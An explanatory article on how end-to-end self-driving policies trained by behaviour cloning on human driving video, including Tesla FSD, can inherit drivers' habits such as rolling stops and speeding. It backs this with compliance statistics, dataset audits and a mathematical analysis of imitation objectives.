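# End-to-end driving systems trained on human driving video, and the bad habits they may inherit

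## How a car learns to drive from recordings of people

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network, trained as a whole, that turns camera images and other sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and speed. Most developers first train it on recordings of people driving. The network learns to predict what the driver did, and a car that acts on those predictions drives somewhat like the people in the recordings. Those people mostly drive well, but they also roll through stop signs and exceed speed limits, and the basic method doesn't distinguish their skills from their bad habits. The best-known product of this kind is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system under which a human must watch the road and remains responsible. Most of the public evidence about copied habits concerns FSD.

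### Written rules and learned driving

The older design splits the work among modules. Perception finds cars, lanes and signs in the sensor data, prediction forecasts where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers build and tune each module separately. Programmers write traffic law mostly into the planner, for example as a rule that the car must stop at the line if perception detects a stop sign. When the car fails to stop, an engineer can check whether perception missed the sign or the planner contained a different instruction.

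Roads produce more odd situations than any team can write rules for. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, give that as the main reason the industry moved away from this design. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add a subtler problem: engineers may tune a perception module to detect objects well and still lose information that the planner needed. Training every part for the final driving task avoids this. The resulting system need not be a black box. Many current systems keep internal maps, lists of objects and even safety filters, so a car can run an end-to-end policy with written rules around it. Guan and colleagues still count these systems as end-to-end because the driving task shapes the training of the parts.

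A demonstration is a recorded stretch of human driving that pairs camera images with what the driver did next. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network, called the policy, to predict the driver's actions from the images. The network receives the images from one moment and proposes a path. A training program compares this path with what the human did and adjusts the network's internal weights to slightly reduce the difference, which engineers measure with a loss function. This repeats over a huge number of clips. Developers usually give the network the route as well, since the right steering at a junction depends on where the car is going. The procedure never checks whether the human's action was lawful. Guan and colleagues describe a recorded path as "one human driver's realization under one interaction history", which is not the same as the correct answer.

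Testing comes in two forms. In an open-loop test, the policy makes a plan for a recorded scene, and the tester measures how far the plan differs from what the human did. The plan never moves a car. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but it cannot show whether the policy recovers from its own mistakes. It is even less suited to testing whether the policy obeys traffic law, because if the recorded driver rolled through a stop sign, a plan that does the same scores better than a plan that stops.

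In a closed-loop test, either in a simulator or on a road, the policy's actions determine what its cameras record next. A small steering error moves the car slightly off course, where the cameras record a view that is rare in human recordings, and the next error may be larger. Closed-loop tests reveal this drift, but they reveal a rolling stop only if the scoring counts it as a fault.

### From ALVINN to Tesla's version 12

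Histories of the field usually begin in 1989 at Carnegie Mellon University, where Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained a small network on 1,200 computer-generated road images. Geometry determined the correct answer for each image, which was the curve that would bring the vehicle to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The network then steered a converted Chevrolet van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. This first ALVINN did not learn from human driving, so it had no human habits to pick up.

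A 1991 follow-up, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, introduced human driving as training data. A person drove the van at about four miles per hour for about five minutes while the network trained on the camera image and the person's steering. The network could then drive the van alone at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road not used in training.

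A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contains no examples of getting back there after a drift. Pomerleau created these examples in software by shifting each image sideways to make 14 extra views and correcting the steering for each. A long straight stretch would also have taught the network always to steer straight ahead, so the training program kept a varied store of 200 scenes and refreshed it continually. It discarded some scenes at random, because the driver occasionally steered wrongly for a moment and those examples would otherwise have piled up. This very early safeguard against bad demonstrations works only for isolated slips, since an error the driver made every time would have stayed in the store as correct steering.

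In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company NVIDIA applied the same method with a much larger neural network and about 72 hours of driving. They read the steering angle from the car's internal data network and told their drivers to stay attentive but otherwise drive as usual. They kept only the stretches in which the driver was holding a lane. Before going on the road, they ran a closed-loop test in a simulator, which altered recorded video so that each new image matched where the neural network's steering would have put the car. The simulator logged an intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the real car then steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

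That network controlled only the steering, so it could not have learned to speed or roll through a stop sign, even if its drivers did. A network can copy those habits only when its developer also has it control speed and handle junctions.

Tesla trained version 12 of FSD, its driving software, on video of people driving. By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars, according to a passage of Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk quoted in *From Elon Musk, the book* (Greenspun, 2023). Version 12 had no line of code telling the car to stop at a stop sign. During a live-streamed drive through Palo Alto in August 2023, Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ control code and that version 12 had "basically none of that", according to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023).

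Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tesla North's *2024.15.15 Release Notes* (2024), describe a single network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaces the old code for city streets. According to Fortune (2025), other driving did not switch over until the end of September 2024. Nebot and Berrio Perez therefore overstate the change when they write that version 12 replaced the entire driving stack. Complaints about a Tesla speeding on a highway in the summer of 2024 are poor evidence about imitation, because the car was probably following written code.

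### Who trains this way in late 2026

Tesla began sending version 15 to its first users in November 2026. The release notes describe an upgrade of the whole end-to-end driving network, according to *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. In *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its bid for European approval, Tesla writes that the network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and lists a good grasp of traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of that learning. Taken literally, this means the car obeys traffic rules as well as the drivers in the footage did, unless later training or added code changes its behavior.

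Tesla's system very likely includes some added code. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that version 15 can slow for a speed camera, and that if the driver overrides it twice at the same camera, the car saves the preference. Imitation alone can't easily explain a memory tied to one particular camera.

NVIDIA is more explicit about keeping hand-written rules. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, it runs an end-to-end system for the core driving and, in parallel, a "classical" safety system as a guardrail. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has listed the parts as Alpamayo (a model that takes in video and shows its reasoning), a policy and safety evaluator, and classical driving tools. A guardrail against collisions alone would allow a slow roll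 across an empty junction, so whether it catches rolling stops depends on what else its engineers wrote into it.

Nebot and Berrio Perez report that the American carmaker Rivian plans to train large driving models on data from its own fleet. The British company Wayve, the American company comma.ai and several leading Chinese carmakers, including XPeng and Li Auto, describe their driving software as end-to-end.

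Accounts of how the commercial products work rely largely on the companies' word. This includes the near-absence of written code in Tesla's version 12, the quality of the drivers it imitates, and how NVIDIA divides work between the network and the guardrail. Guan and colleagues excluded purely proprietary systems from their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them. Tesla's claim that version 15 brings a 25-fold improvement in safety-critical situations is also hard to check because, as Nedelea points out, the company has not given the starting figure.

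### Fleet recordings and dashcam video

Fleet data comes from customers' cars or from cars that employees drive. The car can store its video together with the steering angle, pedal positions and speed, so the recording shows both the road and what the driver did. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, list instrumented test fleets, crowdsourced vehicles and "shadow mode", in which the software makes plans in the background while a person drives. They consider region-specific driving habits an advantage of such data, which is reasonable for how people merge in Shanghai but less so for how they treat stop signs. Because each fleet recording comes from a known car, a developer can in principle gather many clips from that car and judge its driver over months.

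Ordinary dashcam video from the web shows the road but doesn't record how the driver used the steering wheel and pedals, so a developer has to infer these actions. One way is to track how kerbs and lamp posts shift from frame to frame, which shows how the camera moved and therefore roughly how the car turned and how fast it went.

Another route treats the other cars in view as the demonstrators. Guan and colleagues name two methods that draw on surrounding vehicles in this way, Learning by Watching and Learning From All Vehicles. Applied to a dashcam clip, the idea works roughly like this:

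1. A perception program finds a neighbouring car in each frame and estimates its distance and direction.
2. The program corrects for the recording car's own movement, which leaves the neighbour's path over the ground.
3. It reconstructs the scene from the neighbour's position, including the lanes, signs and vehicles ahead of that driver. Some of this is guesswork, since the camera may never have had a view of the pedestrian for whom the neighbour braked.
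4. The neighbour's path over the next few seconds becomes "what the driver did", and behaviour cloning proceeds as usual.

One clip can yield many demonstrations, but with some loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues warn that automatic labelling introduces misalignment, drift over time and noise. Small errors matter a great deal at a stop sign. A full stop and a slow roll differ by only a few kilometres per hour, so estimating speed from distant pixels can easily turn one into the other. A fleet car's own speed record is much better evidence.

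The method also doesn't identify the neighbouring driver. That person is in the picture for only a few seconds, so nobody can find out whether they roll through every stop sign or did so once. A developer can still grade the driving in the clip, but can't use it to select drivers who are careful in general. The person who filmed the clip is only a little easier to trace, perhaps through an account name.

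A network can learn from internet video what a chain on the road looks like without learning to copy how drivers responded to it. Tesla trained version 15's visual encoder, the part that converts images into an internal description of the scene, on millions of internet videos, and uses the same encoder in its humanoid robot, Optimus. According to 凤凰网, the stated aims are better generalisation and more efficient use of data. Version 15's navigation, however, does learn to copy people. It trains on the routes that Tesla drivers choose, so far mainly near the start and end of a trip.

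### Three causes of a violation

Musk's drive in August 2023 included two different kinds of error. At one stop sign the car slowed, crossed the painted line and carried on without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and sat beside Musk, said that hardly any people in Tesla's data stopped completely. This fits an inherited habit, a violation that the policy commits because the people it copied often did the same in such situations. Later the car almost ran a red light, and Musk had to intervene. Kothari describes the system as apparently confused. Attentive drivers do not routinely set off into a red light, so copying explains little here, and the event looks like a driving failure caused by misperception, poor control or an unfamiliar situation. Both diagnoses rest on the car's outward behaviour and Elluswamy's remark.

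Some traffic violations are deliberate settings, meaning that the developer knowingly permits them or lets the user select them. For example, Tesla asks regulators in its European dossier to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

The causes can combine. A network may pick up speeding from its demonstrations, and the developer may notice and decide to allow it. It is still useful to separate the causes because they call for different remedies. More footage of the same kind tends to help with a driving failure, because the unfamiliar situation becomes familiar. It makes an inherited habit worse, or at best no better. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that imitation in general reproduces "human-style biases", and they look to reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to overcome them. A deliberate setting needs no new training if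 the developer can change it directly.

Who is responsible for the violation depends on the type of service. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system on the engineering society SAE's scale, meaning the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to supervise and step in. The level describes how responsibility is divided and indicates little about technical ability, as Tesla stresses. Mercedes launched its NVIDIA-based system as "Level 2+", which also requires the driver to pay attention at all times, according to the news site Electrek.

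A driverless taxi has no supervising driver. Tesla opened its taxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. By July 2026 its taxis were running unsupervised in six cities in two states, on an early build of version 15, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Closely related software thus drives both the taxis and the supervised cars, but the two kinds of car produce different evidence. When a supervising driver brakes at a stop sign, that prevents a violation, and an observer at the kerb can't tell what the policy would have done. In an unsupervised taxi, the observer sees what the policy does unless a remote operator steps in.

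## How often human drivers break the rules in the footage

A policy can inherit a habit only if the habit is common in its demonstrations. According to Kothari, Elluswamy said during Musk's 2023 drive that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* gives a fuller account of the exchange. Musk first said about 5%, and his companion corrected him, saying, in Notebookcheck's paraphrase, that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete zero "at all stop signs".

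Those last words could mean that one stop in 200 is complete, or that one driver in 200 stops completely every time, which is a much weaker claim. Suppose every driver made a full stop at a random 24% of signs, a rate roadside observers have found. About 1.4% of drivers would still have a perfect record after three signs, and about 0.3% after four. On the second reading, then, Tesla's number could be true even if drivers stopped fully at about a quarter of signs. Neither account gives the number of drivers, the speed that counted as zero or the type of junction, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right.

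### Stop signs

In roadside counts, far more than 0.5% of drivers stop fully. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions over five hours. About 24% stopped fully, nearly 71% rolled through and 5.5% did not stop at all. For the *Driver Behavior Study*, the cycling group Bicycle Colorado and the traffic-camera company Obvio AI filmed 37 stop signs for half an hour each. Nearly half of the drivers treated them as yield signs. In British Columbia, volunteers watched 1,923 vehicles at six junctions and counted 321 rolling or missed stops, or about 17%, according to Fraser Valley News Network (2019).

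Some of this spread comes from the definition of a stop. The British Columbia article suggests that the volunteers may have been very generous in what they counted. One study in azbikelaw's *Stop Sign Compliance*, an annotated list of research, required the car to stand still for two seconds, which is longer than the law demands, and recorded 24.1% full stops. A car's own wheel sensors register creeping at one kilometre per hour as movement, while a person at the kerb would probably count the car as stopped. This may explain part of Tesla's very low figure.

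Cross traffic matters at least as much. Drivers who have to wait for a crossing car will stop regardless of the sign, so the many full stops at busy junctions are weak evidence of habit. In the same list, azbikelaw quotes a 1988 paper by McKelvie and Schamer in which compliance fell to 15% when no other vehicles were present. That figure better measures what drivers do by choice, and it is still thirty times Tesla's.

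Drivers tend to roll over the line where a hedge or a bank hides the crossing road, and they slow down most at the point where they can finally see it. Researchers at Iowa State University studied recordings from inside cars at rural junctions and found that drivers reacted earlier where there was signing on the pavement and later when turning right.

Drivers also behave differently when they know someone is watching. The British Columbia volunteers were there partly to remind drivers of their obligations, so many drivers presumably noticed them. Obvio says its automated enforcement cut stop-sign running in school zones in Prince George's County, Maryland, by nearly 70% in four months. The company is describing its own product, but a reduction is plausible. Tesla customers have cameras all around their cars but no reason to expect a ticket from them.

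The counts make it likely that most drivers roll through stops when the junction is clear. They do not support the conclusion that only 0.5% of individual stops are complete, unless Tesla's threshold for a complete stop was extremely strict. The Colorado count is also an imperfect general estimate, because the organisers picked sites where residents had raised safety concerns and both organisations campaign for camera enforcement.

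### Speeding

Governments measure speeding much more carefully. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, recorded speeds at about 720 sites in summer 2015 for its *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018), using sensors on the road surface and radar beside freeways. On freeways and other limited-access roads, 70.1% of vehicles exceeded the limit, compared with 58.7% on major arterials and 60.3% on smaller arterials and collector roads. The abstract of NHTSA's full report gives slightly lower figures of 68%, 56% and 58%.

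Speeding by larger margins was less common, with about 45% of freeway vehicles more than 5 mph over the limit and about 20% more than 10 mph over. The typical freeway driver was therefore speeding, but by less than 5 mph. A policy that copied this driver would break the law nearly all the time on an open freeway, even though it would never drive fast by local standards.

British figures are newer and lower. In free-flowing traffic in 2024, 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% on motorways, but only 9% on single carriageways under the national speed limit (Department for Transport, 2025). Road Safety GB's *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024* reports that 76% of cars were speeding on 20 mph roads, although the department cautions that free-flowing traffic is not typical of most such roads. The share more than 10 mph over the limit was 10% on 20 mph roads, 7% on motorways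 and 4% on 30 mph roads.

The contrast between 76% and 9% matters because a policy trained on British driving could inherit speeding on one kind of road and not on another. British drivers speed where the limit is below the pace that feels natural, rather than on all roads alike. On country roads, bends and oncoming traffic probably keep most of them under the limit anyway.

### Violations in public driving datasets

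Roadside surveys cover drivers in general, who may differ from the drivers in a training set. A few researchers have looked for violations in the datasets themselves.

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules*, examined the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 103,354 segments of 20 seconds from six US cities. Once per second, they divided the speed limit by each vehicle's speed and capped the result at 1:

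$$RC^{speed} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{limit}}{\text{speed}}\right)$$

A score of 1 means the vehicle kept to the limit, and a score of 0.8 means it was 25% over. Vehicles strictly obeyed the limit more than 60% of the time, and scores below 0.75 were rare. The researchers interpret this as drivers usually going no more than 25% over the limit, but by their formula a score of 0.75 is a third over. They discarded vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit, to leave out parked and congested traffic. With those vehicles included, the share obeying the limit would have been higher. So speeding is less common in this dataset than in NHTSA's survey, though still very common.

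To measure following distance, they projected each vehicle three seconds ahead at its current speed and checked whether it would hit another vehicle. Just over half of drivers always kept the full three seconds. Almost 80% scored at least 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.25 seconds. A three-second gap is recommended but not legally required in the United States, so many of the shorter gaps were probably lawful. Some of the worst scores came from data errors in which the detected outlines of two vehicles overlapped.

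Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), at Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, applied cruder tests to more datasets in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*. They analysed nuPlan, Argoverse 2, Lyft and DeepUrban. They flagged any speed above 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h, whatever the actual limit was. This flagged 1.3% of the tracked road users in nuPlan's training data, 4.5% in Lyft's and 6.3% in Argoverse 2's. These percentages are not speeding rates, because the test flags a car doing a lawful 60 km/h and misses one doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

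Kurenkov and colleagues' figures for crossing solid lines are closer to a count of real violations, and they are low: 0.04% of road users in DeepUrban, about 0.8% in Argoverse 2, and between 0.9% and 1.8% in the two parts of nuPlan. Measurement error affects even these figures. Some vehicles in the Lyft data appear to travel at almost 100 metres per second, and others appear to point in the wrong direction. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend robust filtering of some datasets for noise as well as for bad driving. Without it, a developer may train a policy on violations that no human committed.

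Neither audit includes nuScenes, another widely used dataset, and neither counts rolling stops or red-light running. The roadside studies are still the better source on stop-sign violations.

Breaking a rule is also not always bad driving. For *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) searched a public collection of more than 300,000 clips for segments in which the human driver scored badly on automatic tests, then asked reviewers whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. The reviewers labelled only 15.3% of 33,577 two-second windows as failures. In many of the others, the driver had a good reason for breaking the rule, such as needing to leave the lane to get around an obstacle.

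This result means that a developer can't simply delete every clip in which a driver broke a rule, because many of those clips show good driving. It doesn't justify rolling stops or speeding, though. The seven tests, which come from the NAVSIM benchmark, cover collisions, lanes, progress and comfort, but not stop signs or speed limits. The reviewers were also judging whether the driving was reasonable, and plenty of people would call a slow roll across an empty junction reasonable.

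### Turn signals, red lights and wrong-way driving

Evidence on turn signals is limited. *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (2025) includes dashcam clips labelled for risky events and turn signal use. Drivers of the recording cars used the signal improperly in 130 of 279 labelled turns (47%) and 12 of 116 labelled lane changes (10%). The clips were selected for events such as harsh braking and rolling stops, so the drivers had often done something else wrong too. Careful drivers may signal much more reliably.

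The best available numbers on running red lights come from drivers' own reports. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) is a nationally representative survey of 2,699 US drivers, conducted for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. In the survey, 28% of drivers said that in the past 30 days they had driven through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely. The true share may be higher, because people tend to under-report conduct that looks bad.

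The rate per traffic light must be far lower. More than half of the drivers who admitted running a red light had done so just once in the month, and hardly any said they did it regularly. If "a few times" means about three and a driver passes 100 signals a month, drivers run the light at fewer than one signal in a hundred. This is a rough estimate, but running red lights would not be normal behaviour under any plausible assumptions.

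In the same survey, about 48% of respondents said they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past month, and only about a sixth of them had done it just once. About 22% admitted to aggressive driving, which the survey defined as switching lanes quickly or following very closely, and over a third of them had done it only once.

The survey does not list wrong-way driving, and neither dataset audit counts it. It is presumably very rare among attentive drivers, who have nothing to gain from it.

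### Majority habits and occasional lapses

The table lists violations roughly from most to least common. It includes violations that most drivers commit in a given situation, as well as those that only a few drivers commit or that many commit once in a while. Training footage will show the first kind constantly and the second hardly ever. The figures use different units, as some count vehicles passing a point and others count drivers over a month.

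| Violation | How common | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling through or ignoring a stop sign | 17% to 76% of vehicles; Tesla's statement implies up to 99.5% | Fraser Valley News Network, NBC Connecticut, Notebookcheck | Majority habit when the junction is clear |
| Speeding by any amount | 59% to 70% of US vehicles; 43% to 44% of British cars on 30 mph roads and motorways | NHTSA, Department for Transport | Majority habit on many roads |
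| Following within three seconds | Just under half of drivers | Bogdoll and colleagues | Common, and often lawful |
| Improper signalling in a turn | 47% of turns in selected clips | *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* | Unclear |
| Speeding by more than 10 mph | 18% to 20% of US vehicles; 4% to 10% of British cars | NHTSA, Road Safety GB | Minority habit |
| Running a red light | 28% of drivers at least once a month; probably under 1% of signals | Zhang and Steinbach | Occasional lapse |
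| Crossing a solid line | 0.04% to 1.8% of tracked road users | Kurenkov and colleagues | Occasional lapse |
| Driving the wrong way | No count | None | Presumably a rare lapse |

Whether a violation is a majority habit depends on the circumstances. Rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction is a majority habit, but doing so in front of a crossing car is not. Similarly, drivers commonly exceed a freeway speed limit by 3 mph but not by 15 mph.

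### Professional drivers

Employees' footage should contain fewer violations than customers' footage, at least if the developer asks for lawful driving. Employees know that the company can review the recordings, and it can dismiss those who ignore its rules. In 2016, NVIDIA told its drivers only to stay attentive and otherwise drive as usual, which would leave ordinary habits in place.

People who drive for a living also break traffic rules. In Britain in 2024, 45% of light commercial vehicles were speeding on 30 mph roads and 47% on motorways, slightly more than among cars, according to Road Safety GB. In Connecticut, reporters filmed what looked like a state police car and a paratransit van driving through stop signs. These drivers had schedules or emergencies that a data-collection driver may not have, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that instructions and supervision matter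 more than professional status.

### What a recording leaves out

A clip shows what the driver did but usually not why. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may be in a hurry, may not have noticed the sign, or may be edging forward to see past a hedge. Behaviour cloning treats all three as the same example. Feest had a similar problem when he observed drivers at stop signs in California for *Compliance with Legal Regulations*. A driver who stops may accept the rule or may merely fear a penalty, and an observer can't tell which. Cameras facing the driver help a little. The labels in *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* include phone use, smoking and other signs of distraction, which could identify some inattentive drivers.

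Footage also rarely shows the harm that breaking a rule can cause. The same dashcam set has 392 rolling stops and three crashes. Because of how the clips were selected, these counts can't be used to estimate risk, but they suggest how rarely a network would see the consequences of a bad habit. Crash records do show them. Bicycle Colorado reports that in 2024 the Colorado State Patrol responded to 401 crashes caused by drivers at intersections, including at red lights and stop signs, and that these crashes injured 85 people and killed three. Nearly every clip of a driver speeding ends with the car arriving safely, but NHTSA links about 27% of fatal US crashes to speeding.

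### What drivers do and what they approve of

Many drivers admit to running red lights even though they consider it unacceptable. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2015 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, 93.5% of drivers called it unacceptable to run a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely, but 38.7% admitted doing so in the past month. Even if everyone who found it acceptable had done it, at least about 32% of drivers had done it despite calling it unacceptable.

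Zhang and Steinbach found a similar pattern in the 2025 survey, although they asked instead whether "people who are important to you" would approve. About 95% of drivers expected disapproval for running a red light and 83% for driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, which nearly half had recently done. Most drivers also think the problem lies with others: 78% said they drove more safely than other people, and only 1% said less safely.

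How much weight this disapproval deserves is debatable. It is easy to tell a researcher that speeding is wrong, and support falls when a rule would be enforced. About 90% of respondents expected disapproval for driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street, but only 47% wanted cameras to ticket drivers automatically for exceeding it by more than that. Still, a driver can sincerely hold a standard and fail to meet it when late for work, so people's driving doesn't necessarily reveal their real standards better than their answers do. A passenger couldn't excuse an automated car's speeding in the same way.

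Researchers who build these systems disagree as well. Bogdoll and colleagues want automated cars to learn slight bending of the rules, which they regard as socially accepted and useful for keeping traffic moving. Kurenkov and colleagues write that automated vehicles "must adhere strictly to traffic regulations". The AAA surveys don't show whether drivers accept the most common habits. In 2025, Zhang and Steinbach's questions about speeding started at 10 mph over the limit. They asked how often neighbours come to a complete stop at stop signs, and 47% answered always or almost always, but they did not ask drivers whether they roll through stop signs themselves or think it is wrong.

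## How copying turns a common habit into the car's habit

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict what human drivers do, whether or not it is lawful. If most drivers roll through a stop sign when the junction is clear, an accurate policy will predict a roll. What the car then does depends on how its developer turns the prediction into a single action. The car will also make mistakes that it didn't copy from drivers, and some of these look a lot like bad habits.

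### What the training aims at

Let $o$ stand for what the policy observes at one moment (camera images, speed, route), $a$ for what the human driver did next, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ for the probability that the policy assigns to that action. The training program looks for the policy that minimises

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid o)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all recorded moments. The penalty is small if the policy gave a high probability to what the driver did, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, write the same objective the other way up, as maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrations.

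To find the best possible policy, take all the moments with the same observation $o$, and let $p(a \mid o)$ be the share of drivers who chose each action. The average penalty over those moments splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p(a \mid o)\log \pi(a \mid o) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how much the drivers varied and does not depend on the policy. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the drivers'. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi(a \mid o) = p(a \mid o)$ for every action. The best policy therefore reproduces the distribution of human actions. If several people contribute equally to the data, that distribution is the plain average of their individual distributions, as *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out.

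The result assumes unlimited recordings and a network flexible enough to fit them. Real networks only approximate it, but more footage and a bigger network generally bring the policy closer to how people drive, including their habits.

The distribution also depends on what the policy can observe, which may be less than the driver could. Suppose a driver leans forward to see past a hedge, then rolls through if the road is clear and stops if a truck is coming. If the camera shows only the hedge in both cases, the policy learns a mixture of rolling and stopping, and will sometimes roll in front of the truck. *IGDrivSim* (2024) tested such a gap by restricting what a simulated car could observe, and behaviour cloning then did poorly at learning good driving from human demonstrations alone.

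### One stop sign, 1,000 approaches

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recordings of cars approaching a stop sign at a clear junction. In 5 of them the car stops fully, and in the other 995 it passes the sign at 4 mph. The 0.5% share of full stops is Elluswamy's figure from 2023, which may have described drivers rather than individual stops. The other numbers are illustrative.

Many developers train the policy to output a single number or path, and penalise its distance from what the human did. With a squared-error penalty, the best single prediction is the mean:

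$$\frac{5 \times 0 + 995 \times 4}{1000} = 3.98 \text{ mph}$$

With an absolute-error penalty, the best prediction is the median, 4 mph. Predicting 4 mph gives a total error of 20 mph over the 1,000 recordings, while predicting a full stop gives 3,980 mph. With either penalty, the car rolls through every time.

If a policy outputs probabilities, the developer can have the car sample, meaning that it picks an action at random according to the learned probabilities, or always take the most likely action. A car that samples comes to a full stop 0.5% of the time, while one that always takes the most likely action never does.

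Training would heavily penalize a policy for driving lawfully. If the only possible actions are stop and roll, a policy that gives stopping its true probability of 0.5% has an average log penalty of about 0.03. One that gives stopping a 99% probability has an average penalty of about 4.6, roughly 145 times as high.

Roadside observers counted many more full stops than Tesla's 0.5%, so the table repeats the calculation with two higher rates to show how much the result depends on Tesla's figure. The first is the 24% that reporters counted in Connecticut, and the second is an imaginary town where 60% of approaches end in a full stop.

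| How the policy chooses | 0.5% full stops | 24% full stops | 60% full stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (mean) | Always 3.98 mph | Always 3.04 mph | Always 1.6 mph |
| Absolute error (median) | Always 4 mph | Always 4 mph | Always stops |
| Sampling | Stops 0.5% of the time | Stops 24% of the time | Stops 60% of the time |
| Most likely action | Never stops | Never stops | Always stops |

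In this simple version, the conclusion holds even without Tesla's extreme figure. If most drivers roll, a car that copies the median or the most likely action will roll every time. Copying the mean is worse, because the mean speed is zero only if every driver stops.

Existing driving policies use several of these methods. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) trains a small network in the open driving simulator CARLA, with penalties for throttle, brake and steering that all behave like squared error for ordinary differences. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes planners that sort recorded human paths into a fixed menu, assign a probability to each entry and follow the most likely one. Tesla's public descriptions of FSD don't make clear which method it uses.

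Shang and colleagues also object to squared error on safety grounds. In emergency braking, a plan that ends two metres beyond where the human stopped may hit the car in front, while one that ends two metres short is usually safe, but squared error penalises both equally. At a stop sign, it likewise penalises rolling at 4 mph where the human stopped exactly as much as stopping where the human rolled at 4 mph.

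### When the most likely action is lawful

Choosing the most likely action can also remove bad driving. A rough estimate from drivers' own reports is that people run a red light at fewer than one in a hundred signals, so stopping is by far the most likely action at a typical red light. A policy that samples its actions would run red lights about as often as people do, but one that takes the most likely action would run hardly any, provided it perceives the light correctly. Where most drivers roll through a stop sign, though, that second policy would always roll. It would also tend to exceed the limit on an open American freeway, where about 70% of vehicles do, though probably by less than 5 mph.

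The policy copies what most drivers do in each situation. Suppose drivers run 1% of red lights overall, but most of them run the light at one junction because the signal is badly placed. A policy that can recognise the junction will run that light every time. Lapses therefore have to be independent as well as rare. If most drivers make the same error in the same place, it becomes the most likely action there.

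Developers can also lower the *temperature*, which is a compromise between sampling and always taking the most likely action. This usually means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. At $\tau = 0.5$, the full stops in the first column of the table fall from 0.5% to about one in 40,000, and those in the second column fall from 24% to 9%. A modest change in temperature can therefore make the car noticeably less lawful than the drivers it copies, even with the same footage.

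The calculation ignores that drivers roll at different speeds. Suppose 24% stop fully and the rest spread evenly over eight speeds from 1 to 8 mph. Each rolling speed then has a probability of 9.5%, so a full stop is the most likely action, even though 76% of drivers roll. If the developer instead groups the speeds into 1 to 4 mph and 5 to 8 mph, each group has 38%, and the car rolls again. So a planner that picks from a menu of paths could obey or break the law depending on how finely the menu divides slow speeds. A finer menu wouldn't fix the policy if only 0.5% of approaches end in a full stop, since the rolls would have to spread evenly over about 200 entries before a full stop became as likely as any one of them.

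### Chess players and shared mistakes

Chess can be used to test whether a machine can avoid the mistakes of the people it copies. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on human games from the website Lichess, one using players with skill ratings up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The networks predicted the next move from the moves so far, and never received the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels.

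At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player they had copied. They did not at a temperature of 1, which is ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, ordinary sampling can't beat the best player because it gives the average of all the players. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. A weak player may find a reasonable move most of the time, and different players blunder in different ways, so the vote discards the blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few critical positions.

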